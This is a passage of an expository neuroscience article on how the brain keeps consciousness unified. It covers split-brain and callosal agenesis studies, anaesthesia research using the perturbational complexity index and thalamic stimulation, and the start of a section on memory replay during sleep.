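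The drawback is that some responses cannot wait. Dennett and Kinsbourne give the example of a message that a missile was launched at a particular second. The message remains true but may be useless within a minute. Speaking a word takes about 100 ms, so a person who has to answer within 400 ms can use only what has reached the speech areas by 300 ms. Herzog and colleagues note that a reaction to danger may begin before the person has a complete percept.

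A brain can therefore act on one version of events and later report another. In Dennett and Kinsbourne's version of the colour phi experiment, a person responds with a finger to a still red spot, and a moment later sincerely says that the spot was moving. For a few hundred milliseconds, functional unity is incomplete, because different information guides the hand and the voice. This does no lasting harm, since the later version soon replaces the earlier one wherever the brain needs it. But if no connection carried the later version to some part of the brain, that part would continue to act on its own version.

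## How much connection unity needs: split-brain patients and people born without a callosum

Surgeons put some people in nearly this situation to treat severe epilepsy. The operation, called callosotomy, cuts all or part of the corpus callosum to stop seizures spreading between the hemispheres. People with a complete cut are known as split-brain patients. The operation usually spares several smaller bundles of fibers that also cross the midline, and the structures beneath the cortex.

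Estimates of the number of axons in the callosum vary widely. *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* cites a 1954 count of 170 to 190 million, Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, gives about 250 million, and Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues (2024), in *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, give 200 to 800 million. Despite their number, these axons supply only a minority of an area's input. Rizzo, Luppino and Borra (2025), in *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections*, injected dyes into the cortex of 20 macaques and counted the neurons elsewhere that sent axons to the injected areas. On average, the opposite hemisphere contained 17% of these neurons for prefrontal areas, 14% for premotor areas, 9% for most parietal areas and under 3% for the primary motor cortex. After a complete cut, each hemisphere therefore keeps most of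 its long-range input and can go on working.

### What the theories predict

If unity depends on synchrony, a complete cut should divide the mind, because cutting the callosum in cats abolished synchrony between the hemispheres. Routing by rhythm should also fail, since no phase relation helps two areas communicate once the axons between them are cut. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (*Split-Brain*, 2020) infer that workspace theory also predicts two streams of consciousness, because each hemisphere has prefrontal areas that can broadcast to its own side. On the multiple drafts model, the hemispheres would hold different drafts, and a patient's answer would depend on which hemisphere gave it. The travelling-wave account predicts little here, because the best evidence for such waves comes from single areas.

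If a centre beneath the cortex unifies the mind, we would expect the mind to stay unified after surgeons cut the callosum, because they leave the thalamus and the claustrum intact. But each half of the thalamus connects almost only to its own side of the brain, so an intact thalamus might not join the hemispheres.

Partial cuts distinguish between the theories better. If areas must synchronise through direct fibres, only the areas whose fibres survive should stay joined. A workspace might still work with a few surviving fibres, because it only has to share one content at a time. Integrated information theory predicts that the mind stays whole until the cut passes some point and then splits suddenly.

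### The classic experiments

Roger Sperry, Joseph Bogen and Michael Gazzaniga began testing these patients in the early 1960s. Their method works because each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task. A patient looks at the centre of a screen while the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The words appear only briefly, so that the patient can't look at each in turn and let both hemispheres see both. When the experimenter asks what was there, the left hemisphere answers "dog", but when asked for a drawing by the left hand, the right hemisphere draws a fire. The patient never reports a hot dog, because neither hemisphere has both words. Each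 hemisphere understands its own word well enough to act on it, so the failure is in functional unity, not perception.

In another test, the word "Texas" appeared to the left of a patient known as Joe. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, but he could not explain why. MacKay and MacKay later showed Joe a digit on the left and taught him to play a guessing game with himself. He guessed numbers aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the answer was higher or lower, until he named the right digit. De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit but found it hard to say, and that the game may have helped him find the word, even though it looks like two people cooperating.

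Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave normally around other people and say they feel unchanged, although nobody has observed their daily lives in systematic detail. Head and eye movements partly explain this normality, since they let both hemispheres see the same scene within a second or so.

### Divided perception and unified responses

In 2017 Yair Pinto, Edward de Haan and colleagues tested two split-brain patients over many trials with an eye tracker, and had them respond with the left hand, the right hand or speech. The side on which a stimulus appeared affected performance, but the way the patient responded did not. One patient was better at matching pictures on the left and at matching words to pictures on the right, whichever way he answered. These results conflict with the classic view that a patient can respond well to something on the left only with the left hand.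 Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent in control of the whole body.

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga proposed two other explanations. One is that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, at least the upper arm. The other is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere passes information to the other through the body, for instance by a slight eye or face movement that the other can detect.

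Researchers from both sides of the debate, including Pinto and Volz, then set out what they agree on in the 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues. Split-brain patients can detect something anywhere in the visual field and report where it is, with either hand or in words. Most cannot tell whether two objects on opposite sides of the midline are the same. Yet they can judge whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed in succession on opposite sides seem to move. The researchers disagree about whether this remaining unity comes from pathways beneath the cortex, each hemisphere's control of the arm on its own side, cross-cueing or some mixture of the three.

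The amount of information involved could help to decide. Choosing among *n* equally likely options takes

information needed = log₂ *n* bits

so telling a circle from a square takes 1 bit and naming one of five objects takes 2.3. Pinto and colleagues argue that a bodily cue could carry only about 1 bit, which was too little for most of their tasks in 2017. If that is right, a cue would allow a perfect score when there are two options, but with sixteen it would only rule out half of them and raise the chance of a lucky guess from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8. A neural pathway that carried the percept itself would do much better, so researchers could compare the two by adding options.

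By contrast, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) used very few options in *Visual integration across fixation*. They tested a man known as DDC, whose surgeons had removed his whole callosum and cut most of the anterior commissure, a smaller bundle that also joins the hemispheres. He saw two shapes for 0.12 seconds, said whether they matched and rated his confidence. He did better than chance when both shapes were on the same side, but not when there was one on each side. Yet he was highly confident in 52% of the trials with one shape on each side, compared with 21% of the trials with both on the same side. A person's sense of seeing one complete scene is therefore poor evidence that the brain has combined the scene's parts.

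In another experiment, DDC saw a square or a circle on one side and, after a pause, a question mark or an X on either side. He had to name the shape if he saw the question mark and say "X" if he saw the X. He was right in 80.8% of trials when the two items were on opposite sides and in 74.2% when they were on the same side. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the callosum combines the two halves of the scene quickly and automatically, while a slower, deliberate process that does not need the callosum can still pass on abstract information, such as the idea of a circle.

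The experiment is weaker evidence than those scores suggest. In the trials with a question mark, which tested his memory of the shape, DDC scored 68.7% for opposite sides and 58.7% for the same side. Someone who recognised the question mark and guessed between two shapes would score 50%. With at most 48 such trials for each condition, 68.7% is unlikely to be luck, but 58.7% could easily be. The task also required only 1 bit of information, an amount that Pinto's group accepts a cue could carry. The response screen stayed visible until DDC answered, so his right hemisphere could perhaps have given such a cue by moving his eyes towards the shape it had seen. Pinto and colleagues reply that DDC would have noticed this strategy, and that patients have not reported using one.

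New patients have not shown the same unity. In an abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reports that his team gave German patients a version of the 2017 task, tracked their eyes, and found no sign of unified control. Time since surgery may account for some of the difference. Bekir and colleagues' German patients with complete cuts had surgery 6 to 34 months before testing, whereas patients from the Italian centre that treated DDC had their last operation 18 to 24 years before Marcantoni's group scanned them. Twenty years would give a patient time to learn cues, but it would also give surviving pathways time to strengthen.

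Marcantoni and colleagues found that some activity in their six patients' sensory networks still spanned both hemispheres, while activity in association areas was often limited to one. They suggest that pathways beneath the cortex keep the sensory networks linked. But Santander, Simonson and colleagues (2024), in *Splitting the brain*, found that activity in the two halves of the visual network rose and fell together when their patients' eyes were open but not when they were closed. Shared visual input could produce this pattern without any connection between the halves, just as two people watching the same film would show similar activity in their visual areas.

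### One centimetre of callosum

The German group includes a man, BT, whose surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. About 1 cm of the splenium, the rear end of the callosum, remained. *Functional Topography of Human Corpus Callosum* describes the standard map, in which the splenium carries visual information and touch information crosses further forward. Bekir and colleagues therefore expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides and to fail at everything else.

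They compared him with NR, TJ and LJ, three patients who had complete cuts. All four control speech from the left hemisphere. The table covers trials where one hemisphere received the information and the other had to respond, or where the patient had to compare both sides.

| Task | Score from guessing | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 20% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
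| Say whether the fingers on both sides match | 50% | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | not tested | 2 of 4 |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 20% or 25% | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 20% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The three patients with complete cuts did well when the same hemisphere received the information and controlled the response. Across the finger, touch and naming tasks, NR got 16 of 18 right, TJ got 35 of 35 and LJ got 7 of 9. TJ showed the classic pattern. She insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although that hand could point accurately to where someone had touched it. When her right hand failed to arrange coloured blocks into a simple pattern, she blamed her eyesight, and then her left hand built most of the patterns quickly. BT copied every pattern and followed every spoken instruction with both hands.

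Bekir and colleagues counted a patient as disconnected if the patient beat chance when one hemisphere did the whole task but not when information had to cross between hemispheres. With only a few trials per task, this rule can miss partial transfer. In a five-trial task with a 20% chance level, a patient needs at least four correct answers to beat chance, so someone whose true accuracy is 50% would pass only 19% of the time. NR named three of five objects with his left hand and counted as disconnected, while BT named four of five and did not. NR's overall record is much weaker than BT's, with 12 of 28 correct in the table against 27 of 29, but it looks more like a poor connection than none at all. NR also copied every block pattern with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

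Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned this group at rest and compared them with 100 healthy adults. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) reports that four patients had complete cuts, one still had about 62% of the callosum and BT had about 10%. If the callosum has 200 million axons and they are evenly spread, BT kept about 20 million. In the patients with complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was largely uncoupled, and networks that normally span both sides were mostly confined to one. In the two patients with partial cuts, coupling was close to normal throughout the brain, not only in visual areas.

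If only the fibres at the back of the callosum remain, signals between the frontal lobes must detour through the back of the brain. Lemaréchal's atlas gives delays of 17 ms from left frontal to left parietal cortex and 26 ms between the frontal lobes. If the rear crossing also takes 26 ms and the return trip forward takes 17 ms, the detour takes 17 + 26 + 17 = 60 ms, plus each area's response time along the way. That is 2.4 cycles of a 40 Hz gamma rhythm, but only a fifth of the 300 ms that workspace theorists allow for one content. BT's performance therefore fits a slow shared channel well.

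The scans track changes in blood flow that take at least 10 seconds per cycle. A delay of 60 ms is 0.6% of such a cycle, so the scans do not show that fast synchrony survived. The bedside tasks show that enough information crosses for a person to answer correctly within a few seconds, but they did not measure how quickly BT responded, and each answer required at most 2.3 bits.

Bekir and colleagues think BT's brain reorganised itself in the nearly six years between the operation and their first tests. They cite an earlier patient with only a splenium who failed some non-visual tests within six months of surgery. But nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so he may never have had any deficit. The remaining splenium may also have to exceed some minimum size, since another patient with selective deficits may have kept less of it than BT did. And because the tests were simple, they may have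 missed subtler losses from cutting the front of the callosum.

Evidence from children makes reorganisation less certain. Roland, Snyder and colleagues scanned 22 children with epilepsy before a callosotomy and one day after it (*On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity*, 2017). Six of them kept the rear quarter to third of the callosum, more than BT did. In these six, the visual areas of the two hemispheres stayed coupled but the areas for touch and movement did not, as the standard map predicts. Coupling between the frontal lobes fell less than in the 16 children with complete cuts, although both operations cut the frontal fibres. This suggests that some signals took the detour through the back of the brain within a day of surgery.

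Roland's group rescanned three children 2 to 7 years later and found no sign of recovery. But only one of them had a partial cut, and that child was sedated for the later scan, so BT may have recovered even though this child did not. Repeated scans of the same adults would show whether BT did, and Fernandez reports that Miller's team has begun such studies.

### People born without a callosum

Some people never develop a callosum, a condition called callosal agenesis. Many of them do not show the failures that a complete callosotomy causes. Roland and colleagues cite several studies that found nearly normal coupling between these people's hemispheres at rest, including one by Tyszka and colleagues in 2011. An older study found reduced coupling, so the effect probably varies between people.

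People with agenesis have unusual bundles of axons that cross through the midbrain and lower forebrain and link the parietal lobes. In 2014 Tovar-Moll and colleagues proposed that these bundles let touch information pass between the hemispheres. Ordinary adults also have commissures in roughly these places. All four of Bekir's patients kept theirs, but the three whose callosum was completely cut were still disconnected. A route between the hemispheres therefore has to join the areas that need to exchange information.

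Development can provide this because axons are still growing towards their targets. An axon that cannot cross where the callosum should be may grow across somewhere else, and the rest of the brain then develops around that connection, with whatever delay it has. After surgery, an adult brain mostly has to make new use of axons already in place. Any window for rerouting may close early, since Roland's youngest patient with a follow-up scan had a partial cut at age 2 and showed no recovery at 4. This is only one child, though, and researchers have not ruled out slow recovery over decades, since another patient showed partly preserved coupling forty years after surgery.

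People born without a callosum show that unity does not depend on it. They also make it harder to defend any theory that requires precisely matched direct connections, unless their unusual fiber bundles happen to restore the right delays. Their unity is easier to explain if the brain needs only a slow shared channel, because a longer route through the midbrain would still deliver information in time.

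### How many minds

Researchers who accept all these findings can still disagree about how many minds a split-brain patient has. The traditional answer is two, because each hemisphere perceives, understands and acts on information that the other lacks. This fits the case of TJ, whose speaking hemisphere sincerely denied feeling an object in her left hand, although her other hemisphere accurately located touches on that hand in a separate test.

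Surgery only removes connections, so if both hemispheres have minds afterwards, they presumably had them before, and everyone with an intact callosum would be two minds in close contact. Integrated information theory avoids this problem because, among overlapping networks, it counts only the one with the highest phi as conscious. As long as the whole cortex has a higher phi than either half, the halves have no separate minds. Suppose each hemisphere has a phi of 10, and the phi of the whole cortex falls from 30 to 0 in proportion to the fibres cut. There is one mind while more than a third of the fibres remain, and there are two when fewer remain.

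These numbers are invented, because nobody has calculated phi for a human brain. They would give BT two minds, since he kept a tenth of his fibres. In an abstract for the 2026 symposium, Christof Koch counts BT as one mind and takes the German results as support for the sudden split that the theory predicts. For him to be right, the phi of BT's whole cortex must fall much more slowly than the number of fibres. The results also fit a gradual change, because there are only three kinds of patient to compare, with about 62%, 10% and none of the callosum left.

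Pinto and de Haan defend the view that a split-brain patient has one mind with divided perception. They can appeal to neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which holds that a person can be conscious of things without being able to report or combine them. When healthy people track several moving objects, each hemisphere independently follows those in its own half of the scene, yet people seem to experience the whole scene at once. On this view, split-brain patients have a more extreme form of the same separation. But if a failure to combine or report two things never shows that they belong to different minds, it is hard to say what would count against this view.

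The philosopher Tim Bayne has argued that split-brain patients have a single stream of consciousness that switches between the hemispheres. On this view, the patient shown "hot" and "dog" would be conscious of "dog" while speaking and of "hot" while drawing. This explains why patients rarely seem to be in conflict, and it fits with most tests requiring one response at a time. It is harder to reconcile with tasks that the hemispheres seem to perform at the same time, such as searching separate halves of a display, though a defender could say that one of the searches is unconscious.

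Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence. Michael Lockwood and Elizabeth Schechter have discussed the related idea that consciousness may be only partially unified. Suppose a patient sees "hot" with one hemisphere and "dog" with the other, while pathways beneath the cortex give both the same feeling of unease. The unease would be experienced together with "hot" and together with "dog", but "hot" and "dog" would not be experienced together. Functional unity clearly can be partial in this way, since the hemispheres share the location of a flash but not its shape. Partially unified experience is much harder to imagine, but that may be a limit of imagination and not an argument against it.

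de Haan and colleagues propose a test that avoids the problem of shared control over the body. A patient picks one of four options and shows the choice by imagining something specific, such as a particular movement. Researchers then read the choice from each hemisphere separately with a brain scanner. Two independent agents choosing at random would agree in 25% of trials, and one agent would agree with itself nearly always. The comparison needs care, because the hemispheres have shared a lifetime of habits. If both favoured one option 70% of the time and split the rest evenly, they would agree in 52% of trials (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) without any communication. The switching account predicts that only one hemisphere would show a conscious choice on each trial. Partial unity predicts agreement on some kinds of choice and not on others.

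The sudden split is harder to test, because experience could jump at some point along the cut without any jump in behaviour. The last fibre before the split would carry no more information than the one before it. Surgeons sometimes cut the callosum in two stages, as they did in Marcantoni's patients, so researchers could still run the same tests before surgery, between the stages and afterwards. They could also look for patients whose remnant is at the front. Koch places the conscious network at the back of the cortex, and BT kept the fibres that join it. If patients with a remnant of the same size at the front shared information just as well, that would count against Koch's view.

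## What breaks down under general anaesthesia

Unlike split-brain surgery, which cuts the axons connecting the hemispheres, general anaesthesia leaves every axon in place. Yet within minutes the patient stops responding, and usually remembers nothing afterwards. Accounts of the brain's unity disagree about what has failed. Neurons in each area might stop working. They might keep working while signals no longer get from one area to another, as workspace theory and integrated information theory would predict. Distant areas might fall out of synchrony. Or a central structure such as the thalamus might shut down and cause the rest of the brain to shut down too.

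### Sending a pulse into the cortex

Recordings of ongoing activity show which brain areas are active together, but this can happen because a third area drives both. To find out whether signals get from one area to another, researchers stimulate one and measure the response in others. A coil held against the scalp sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull, making neurons in the cortex below fire, and electrodes on the scalp (EEG) record what follows. The pulse bypasses the senses and the person doesn't have to do anything, so the test also works on people who can't respond.

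In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), researchers aimed the pulse at the premotor cortex, an area that helps to plan movements. When people were quietly awake, the stimulated area responded after about 15 ms, and a sequence of waves then moved to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep, which includes the deepest stages, the first response was stronger but soon died out without spreading. The local neurons could clearly still respond, so the failure was in passing the signal on.

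Ferrarelli, Massimini and colleagues (2010), in *Breakdown in cortical effective connectivity during midazolam-induced loss of consciousness*, repeated the test with a sedative. In awake participants, the pulse triggered activity in several areas for more than 300 ms. Under midazolam, the response was shorter and stayed near the coil. Midazolam has an advantage over sleep because researchers can check a sedated person's responsiveness repeatedly, whereas checking a sleeper wakes them.

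### The perturbational complexity index

How far the brain's response to a pulse spreads is not a reliable sign of consciousness. During deep sleep, a strong enough pulse sets off a slow wave over much of the cortex, in which many areas do the same thing for a few hundred milliseconds. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) introduced a score that is low both when the response stays local and when it is widespread but uniform.

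To compute this perturbational complexity index (PCI), the researchers average the responses to 150 or more pulses. From the voltages at 60 electrodes they estimate the electric current at points all over the cortex. They then fill in a table with one row for each point and one column for each moment in the first 300 ms, writing 1 where the current is larger than chance would produce and 0 elsewhere. An algorithm of the kind that compresses computer files works through the table and counts the patterns it has not met before:

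PCI = *c* × log₂*L* ÷ (*L* × *H*)

Here *c* is the number of new patterns and *L* is the number of entries in the table. *H* measures how evenly the entries divide between ones and zeros. It is 1 for an even split and falls towards 0 as the split becomes more uneven. Including *H* corrects for the fact that a nearly empty table is always easy to compress. A table of 100,000 entries, half of them ones, with 3,000 new patterns has a score of 3,000 × 16.6 ÷ 100,000, or 0.50. If many areas respond alike and the count drops to 1,200, the score is 0.20.

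With the same pulse, one volunteer scored 0.51 awake and 0.21 in non-REM sleep. A much stronger pulse during sleep activated far more of the cortex but raised the score only to 0.23. The table gives the ranges for every group Casali's team tested.

| State | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, unresponsive | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon, unresponsive | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
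| Propofol, unresponsive | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Propofol, lighter sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state (awake but with no sign of awareness) | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost entirely paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

No unconscious volunteer scored above 0.31 on the index, and researchers now generally take a lower score to mean that a person is unconscious, according to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*. But the lowest score in the minimally conscious group was 0.32, so the gap is narrow, and the cut-off came from the same volunteers it separates. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) therefore tested the index on 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious before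 testing it on patients who could not. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* reports that the index detected 94% of a group of 38 minimally conscious patients. Nobody can calculate its accuracy for the 43 vegetative patients in the same study, because a high score in someone who never responds could be an error or a sign of hidden consciousness.

For the first 100 ms or so, the complexity of the responses grew at about the same rate in everyone. After that it levelled off in unconscious people but kept growing in those who were awake. In 100 ms a signal could cross between areas five times at 20 ms per crossing, so anaesthesia seems to disrupt prolonged exchange between them most.

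### Cortical patches that switch off at different times

Lewis (2012), in *Rapid fragmentation of neuronal networks at the onset of propofol-induced unconsciousness*, recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients as they received propofol, which strengthens inhibition throughout the brain. As the patients stopped responding, a rhythm slower than one cycle a second appeared in the cortex. According to MIT's *Inside the unconscious brain*, the neurons in each small region fired for a few hundred milliseconds, then fell silent for a few hundred more before starting again. When one region was active, the region receiving its signals was probably silent. Lewis concluded that local networks remain intact but become isolated in time and space.

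Suppose each region is active for 400 ms and then silent for 400 ms. Two regions are active together half the time if they switch in step, a quarter of the time if their timing is unrelated, and never if they are half a cycle apart. In the earlier toy calculation, ignition took 280 ms of back-and-forth signalling, so two regions would have to become active within 120 ms of each other to fit it into one active period. A conduction delay of 20 ms uses up little of that margin, so the silent periods are a much bigger obstacle to ignition than the delay.

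Other evidence also indicates that exchange between brain areas fails more than local responses do. In *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information* (2020), Pullon, Yan and colleagues slowly gave 16 volunteers propofol. Around the moment the volunteers stopped responding, Granger causality between electrodes, a sign that one area influences another, fell abruptly across the head. The change was greatest in slow rhythms, where the median dropped from 0.15 to 0.06. The review *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* reports that the primary sensory areas may still respond to stimuli under propofol.

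However, the evidence that slow rhythms fragment the cortex is thin. neurotaylor's *You're breaking up … anaesthesia and the brain* (2012) points out that Lewis's study had only three patients. Recordings in macaques gave a different result, with local activity also falling sharply. Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, recorded from the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex and the thalamus. Neurons that fired 6 to 8 times a second in waking fired 0.2 to 0.5 times a second during the first, heavy infusion of propofol and 1 to 2 times a second on a lower dose. When the monkeys' eyes closed, though, neurons were still firing at about half their waking rate.

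The slow rhythms in Bastos's monkeys also became more synchronised, between every pair of cortical areas and between each area and the thalamus. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because areas that always switch on half a cycle apart are perfectly coherent but never active together. However, if the lags in the monkeys were short, their cortical areas had plenty of time to communicate, and the low firing rates would better explain the loss of consciousness.

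Either way, the result rules out the idea that synchrony by itself unifies a mind, since synchrony rose when consciousness was lost. The earlier model of two linked oscillators explains why slow rhythms synchronise easily. At 1 Hz, a delay of 20 ms is only 7° of phase, so distant groups lock together without a relay. Cortical activity can also be extremely synchronous during generalised seizures, when people lose consciousness. Supporters of the synchrony account can reply that only fast rhythms matter, and Bastos and colleagues did find weaker synchrony in the theta and beta ranges between some areas. But that loss was smaller than the gain at slow frequencies, and synchrony at 7 to 15 Hz between two frontal areas increased.

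### Waking monkeys through the thalamus

If a central integrator had failed, stimulating it might bring consciousness back. In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) stimulated the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus in anaesthetised macaques. The animals woke while the anaesthetic was still flowing. The effect depended on the site and frequency of stimulation, and 50 pulses a second worked best.

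Bastos and colleagues used stronger currents at 180 pulses a second, over a larger part of the central thalamus, for about 28 seconds at a time. They scored two monkeys from 0 to 6 for opening their eyes, moving their limbs and blinking at a puff of air. A strong current woke the animals, while a weak one had little effect. The researchers then calculated how much of the difference between anaesthesia and waking each measure had recovered:

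| Measure | Recovery during strong stimulation |
|---|---|
| Firing rate | 6–33%, depending on the area |
| Power of slow rhythms | 44–89% |
| Power of gamma rhythms | 47–77% |
| Blinking at air puffs | 36% |

Arousal therefore returned long before firing recovered, which suggests that the pattern of activity matters more than the amount. But beta rhythms in part of the frontal cortex moved even further from their waking level, and heart rate rose above its own. Stimulation may have roused the whole body, and an animal that opens its eyes and blinks is not necessarily aware.

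Tasserie, Uhrig, Dehaene and colleagues (2022) could switch arousal on and off in this way, as they report in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*. Stimulating the central thalamus also increased activity in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. Stimulating the ventral thalamus as a control had no effect on behaviour. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* notes that the team did not run its auditory test of awareness at the control site, so the comparison covers arousal only. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* reports that, in a computer model based on the macaque's wiring, stimulating either part of the thalamus raised integrated information, but stimulating the central part raised it more.

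Waking the cortex is different from integrating its signals, and the thalamus may not be necessary for wakefulness. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes cats that lost all of the thalamus except the part that relays vision. They were awake and moving within 1 to 3 days, although a normal waking EEG took at least 10 days to return. In people, damage confined to the thalamus has not abolished wakefulness either. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (Pal, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that the drug carbachol woke rats under a constant dose of the anaesthetic sevoflurane when delivered to the prefrontal cortex, but not the parietal cortex.

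The best evidence for the role of the thalamus comes from a different anaesthetic. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* reports brain scans in which links within two large cortical networks survived, while links between one of them and the thalamus broke down. The paper concludes that losing the thalamic links is enough to cause unconsciousness. But blood flow and energy use also fell, most of all in the thalamus and these networks, so the lost links may have been one of several effects of the drug.

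### Whether the cortex becomes unstable

Another way to describe the failure is by how the cortex recovers from a disturbance. In the simplest model, a disturbance shrinks or grows by a fixed factor at each time step. With a factor of 0.9, about 35% of it remains after ten steps, and with 0.99, about 90% remains. With a factor above 1, the disturbance grows without limit. A cortex with a factor just below 1 can sustain a signal long enough for it to spread and still settle afterwards.

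Adam Eisen, Earl Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that propofol makes the macaque cortex less stable, so that it takes longer to settle after a sound. *Dynamical criticality during induction of anesthesia in human ECoG recordings* (Alonso, Proekt and colleagues, 2014) had reported the opposite in people with electrodes on the surface of the brain. While they were awake, many patterns of activity in their cortex were at the edge of instability, and propofol made the cortex more stable. Both groups inferred stability from models fitted to short stretches of recording, so the disagreement could come from the choice of model, or from the difference in species or dose. Either change could disrupt communication between brain areas, because signals would die out too soon in a cortex that is too stable and would interfere with later signals in one that is not stable enough.

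In *Propofol anesthesia induces a brain state of intermediate consciousness*, Dissouky, Bröhl and colleagues compared the EEG networks of 10 patients under propofol with those of 51 people awake and 14 asleep. They interpret the drug's effect as a partial loss of consciousness. The patients all had depression and were about to receive electroconvulsive therapy, and ten are too few to settle a question on which the earlier studies disagree.

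One model links the stability of the waking state directly to conduction delay. *Anesthetic action on the transmission delay between cortex and thalamus* proposes that propofol changes how long signals take to travel between the two structures, and that this change produces the extra beta rhythm seen in light sedation. In the model, higher doses make the waking state less stable. The evidence is that the model reproduces the EEG, and it would be much stronger if someone stimulated the thalamus in an animal and timed the spikes that reached the cortex before and after a dose.

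### Unresponsive but conscious

All these experiments treat an unresponsive person as an unconscious one, which is sometimes wrong. Ketamine makes people unresponsive, but many later describe dreams or the feeling of leaving their bodies. In 2015 Simone Sarasso, Mélanie Boly and colleagues found that PCI stayed high under ketamine but was low under propofol and xenon, which matched what volunteers reported after waking. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* describes a similar contrast in one macaque, in which ketamine slightly reduced the rate of bursts of activity across the cortex, while propofol cut it to about a tenth.

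Natural dreams support the same conclusion. In the one person whom Casali's team tested in every stage of sleep, PCI was 0.39 while falling asleep and 0.46 in REM sleep. That person reported a dream on waking from REM. A dreamer's brain is cut off from the outside world while its areas still exchange signals, which suggests that experience depends on the internal exchange. Dreams are hard to explain for any theory that requires contact with the world to fix a present moment.

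Surgical patients can also have connected consciousness, or awareness of their surroundings, during the operation, but muscle relaxants stop them from showing it. Anaesthetists can test for it by tightening a cuff around one forearm before they give the relaxant, so that the hand can still move, and then asking the patient to squeeze. A small minority do, and many of them remember nothing later, so a patient's lack of memory is weak evidence that they were unconscious.

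A study in rats poses the hardest problem for measures of complexity. Pal and colleagues report that consciousness, judged by behaviour, did not always match EEG measures of connectivity, slow rhythms and complexity. If these measures can stay at anaesthetised levels in a rat that is awake, they may partly reflect the drug. The study did not use PCI, which measures the response to a pulse and may be more specific. Anaesthetists could combine PCI with the forearm test by sending pulses into the cortex while asking patients to squeeze. If PCI tracks consciousness, patients who squeeze should score above 0.31 and those who don't should score below it on the same dose of propofol.

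## What the brain reconciles later: memory replay in sleep

In deep sleep, as under propofol, signals spread poorly through the cortex and people are often unconscious. Yet distant parts of the brain still exchange information in short bursts, which seems to help people keep what they learned during the day. This exchange can wait until night because the cortex doesn't have to store a new memory, such as a colleague's name, the same day, as long as another part of the brain can supply it when needed. By contrast, when a driver sees a child step into the road, her visual and motor areas have to exchange information within a fraction of a second.

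### A fast store and a slow store

The theory of complementary learning systems proposes that the hippocampus stores experiences quickly and the cortex learns from them slowly. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, begin with people with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas. One patient, H.M., had much of this tissue surgically removed from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he had great difficulty forming new memories of events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His older memories and intellect seemed intact.

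Animal experiments suggest that memories depend less on the hippocampus over time. In two studies, rats performed at chance if researchers damaged the hippocampal system within a day of training, but much better if the damage came later. Ordinary forgetting would make older memories weaker, so another part of the brain must have strengthened them. The process takes days or weeks in rats, and in some people it may take 15 years or more.

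In McClelland's account, the hippocampus stores a compressed sketch of the cortex's activity during an experience, spread over far fewer neurons. When part of the original pattern recurs, the hippocampus fills in the rest, and its connections back to the cortex recreate the whole pattern there. This also happens during rest and sleep, and each repetition slightly changes the connections within the cortex. Eventually the cortex can produce the pattern without the hippocampus.

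### Why new facts don't go straight into the cortex

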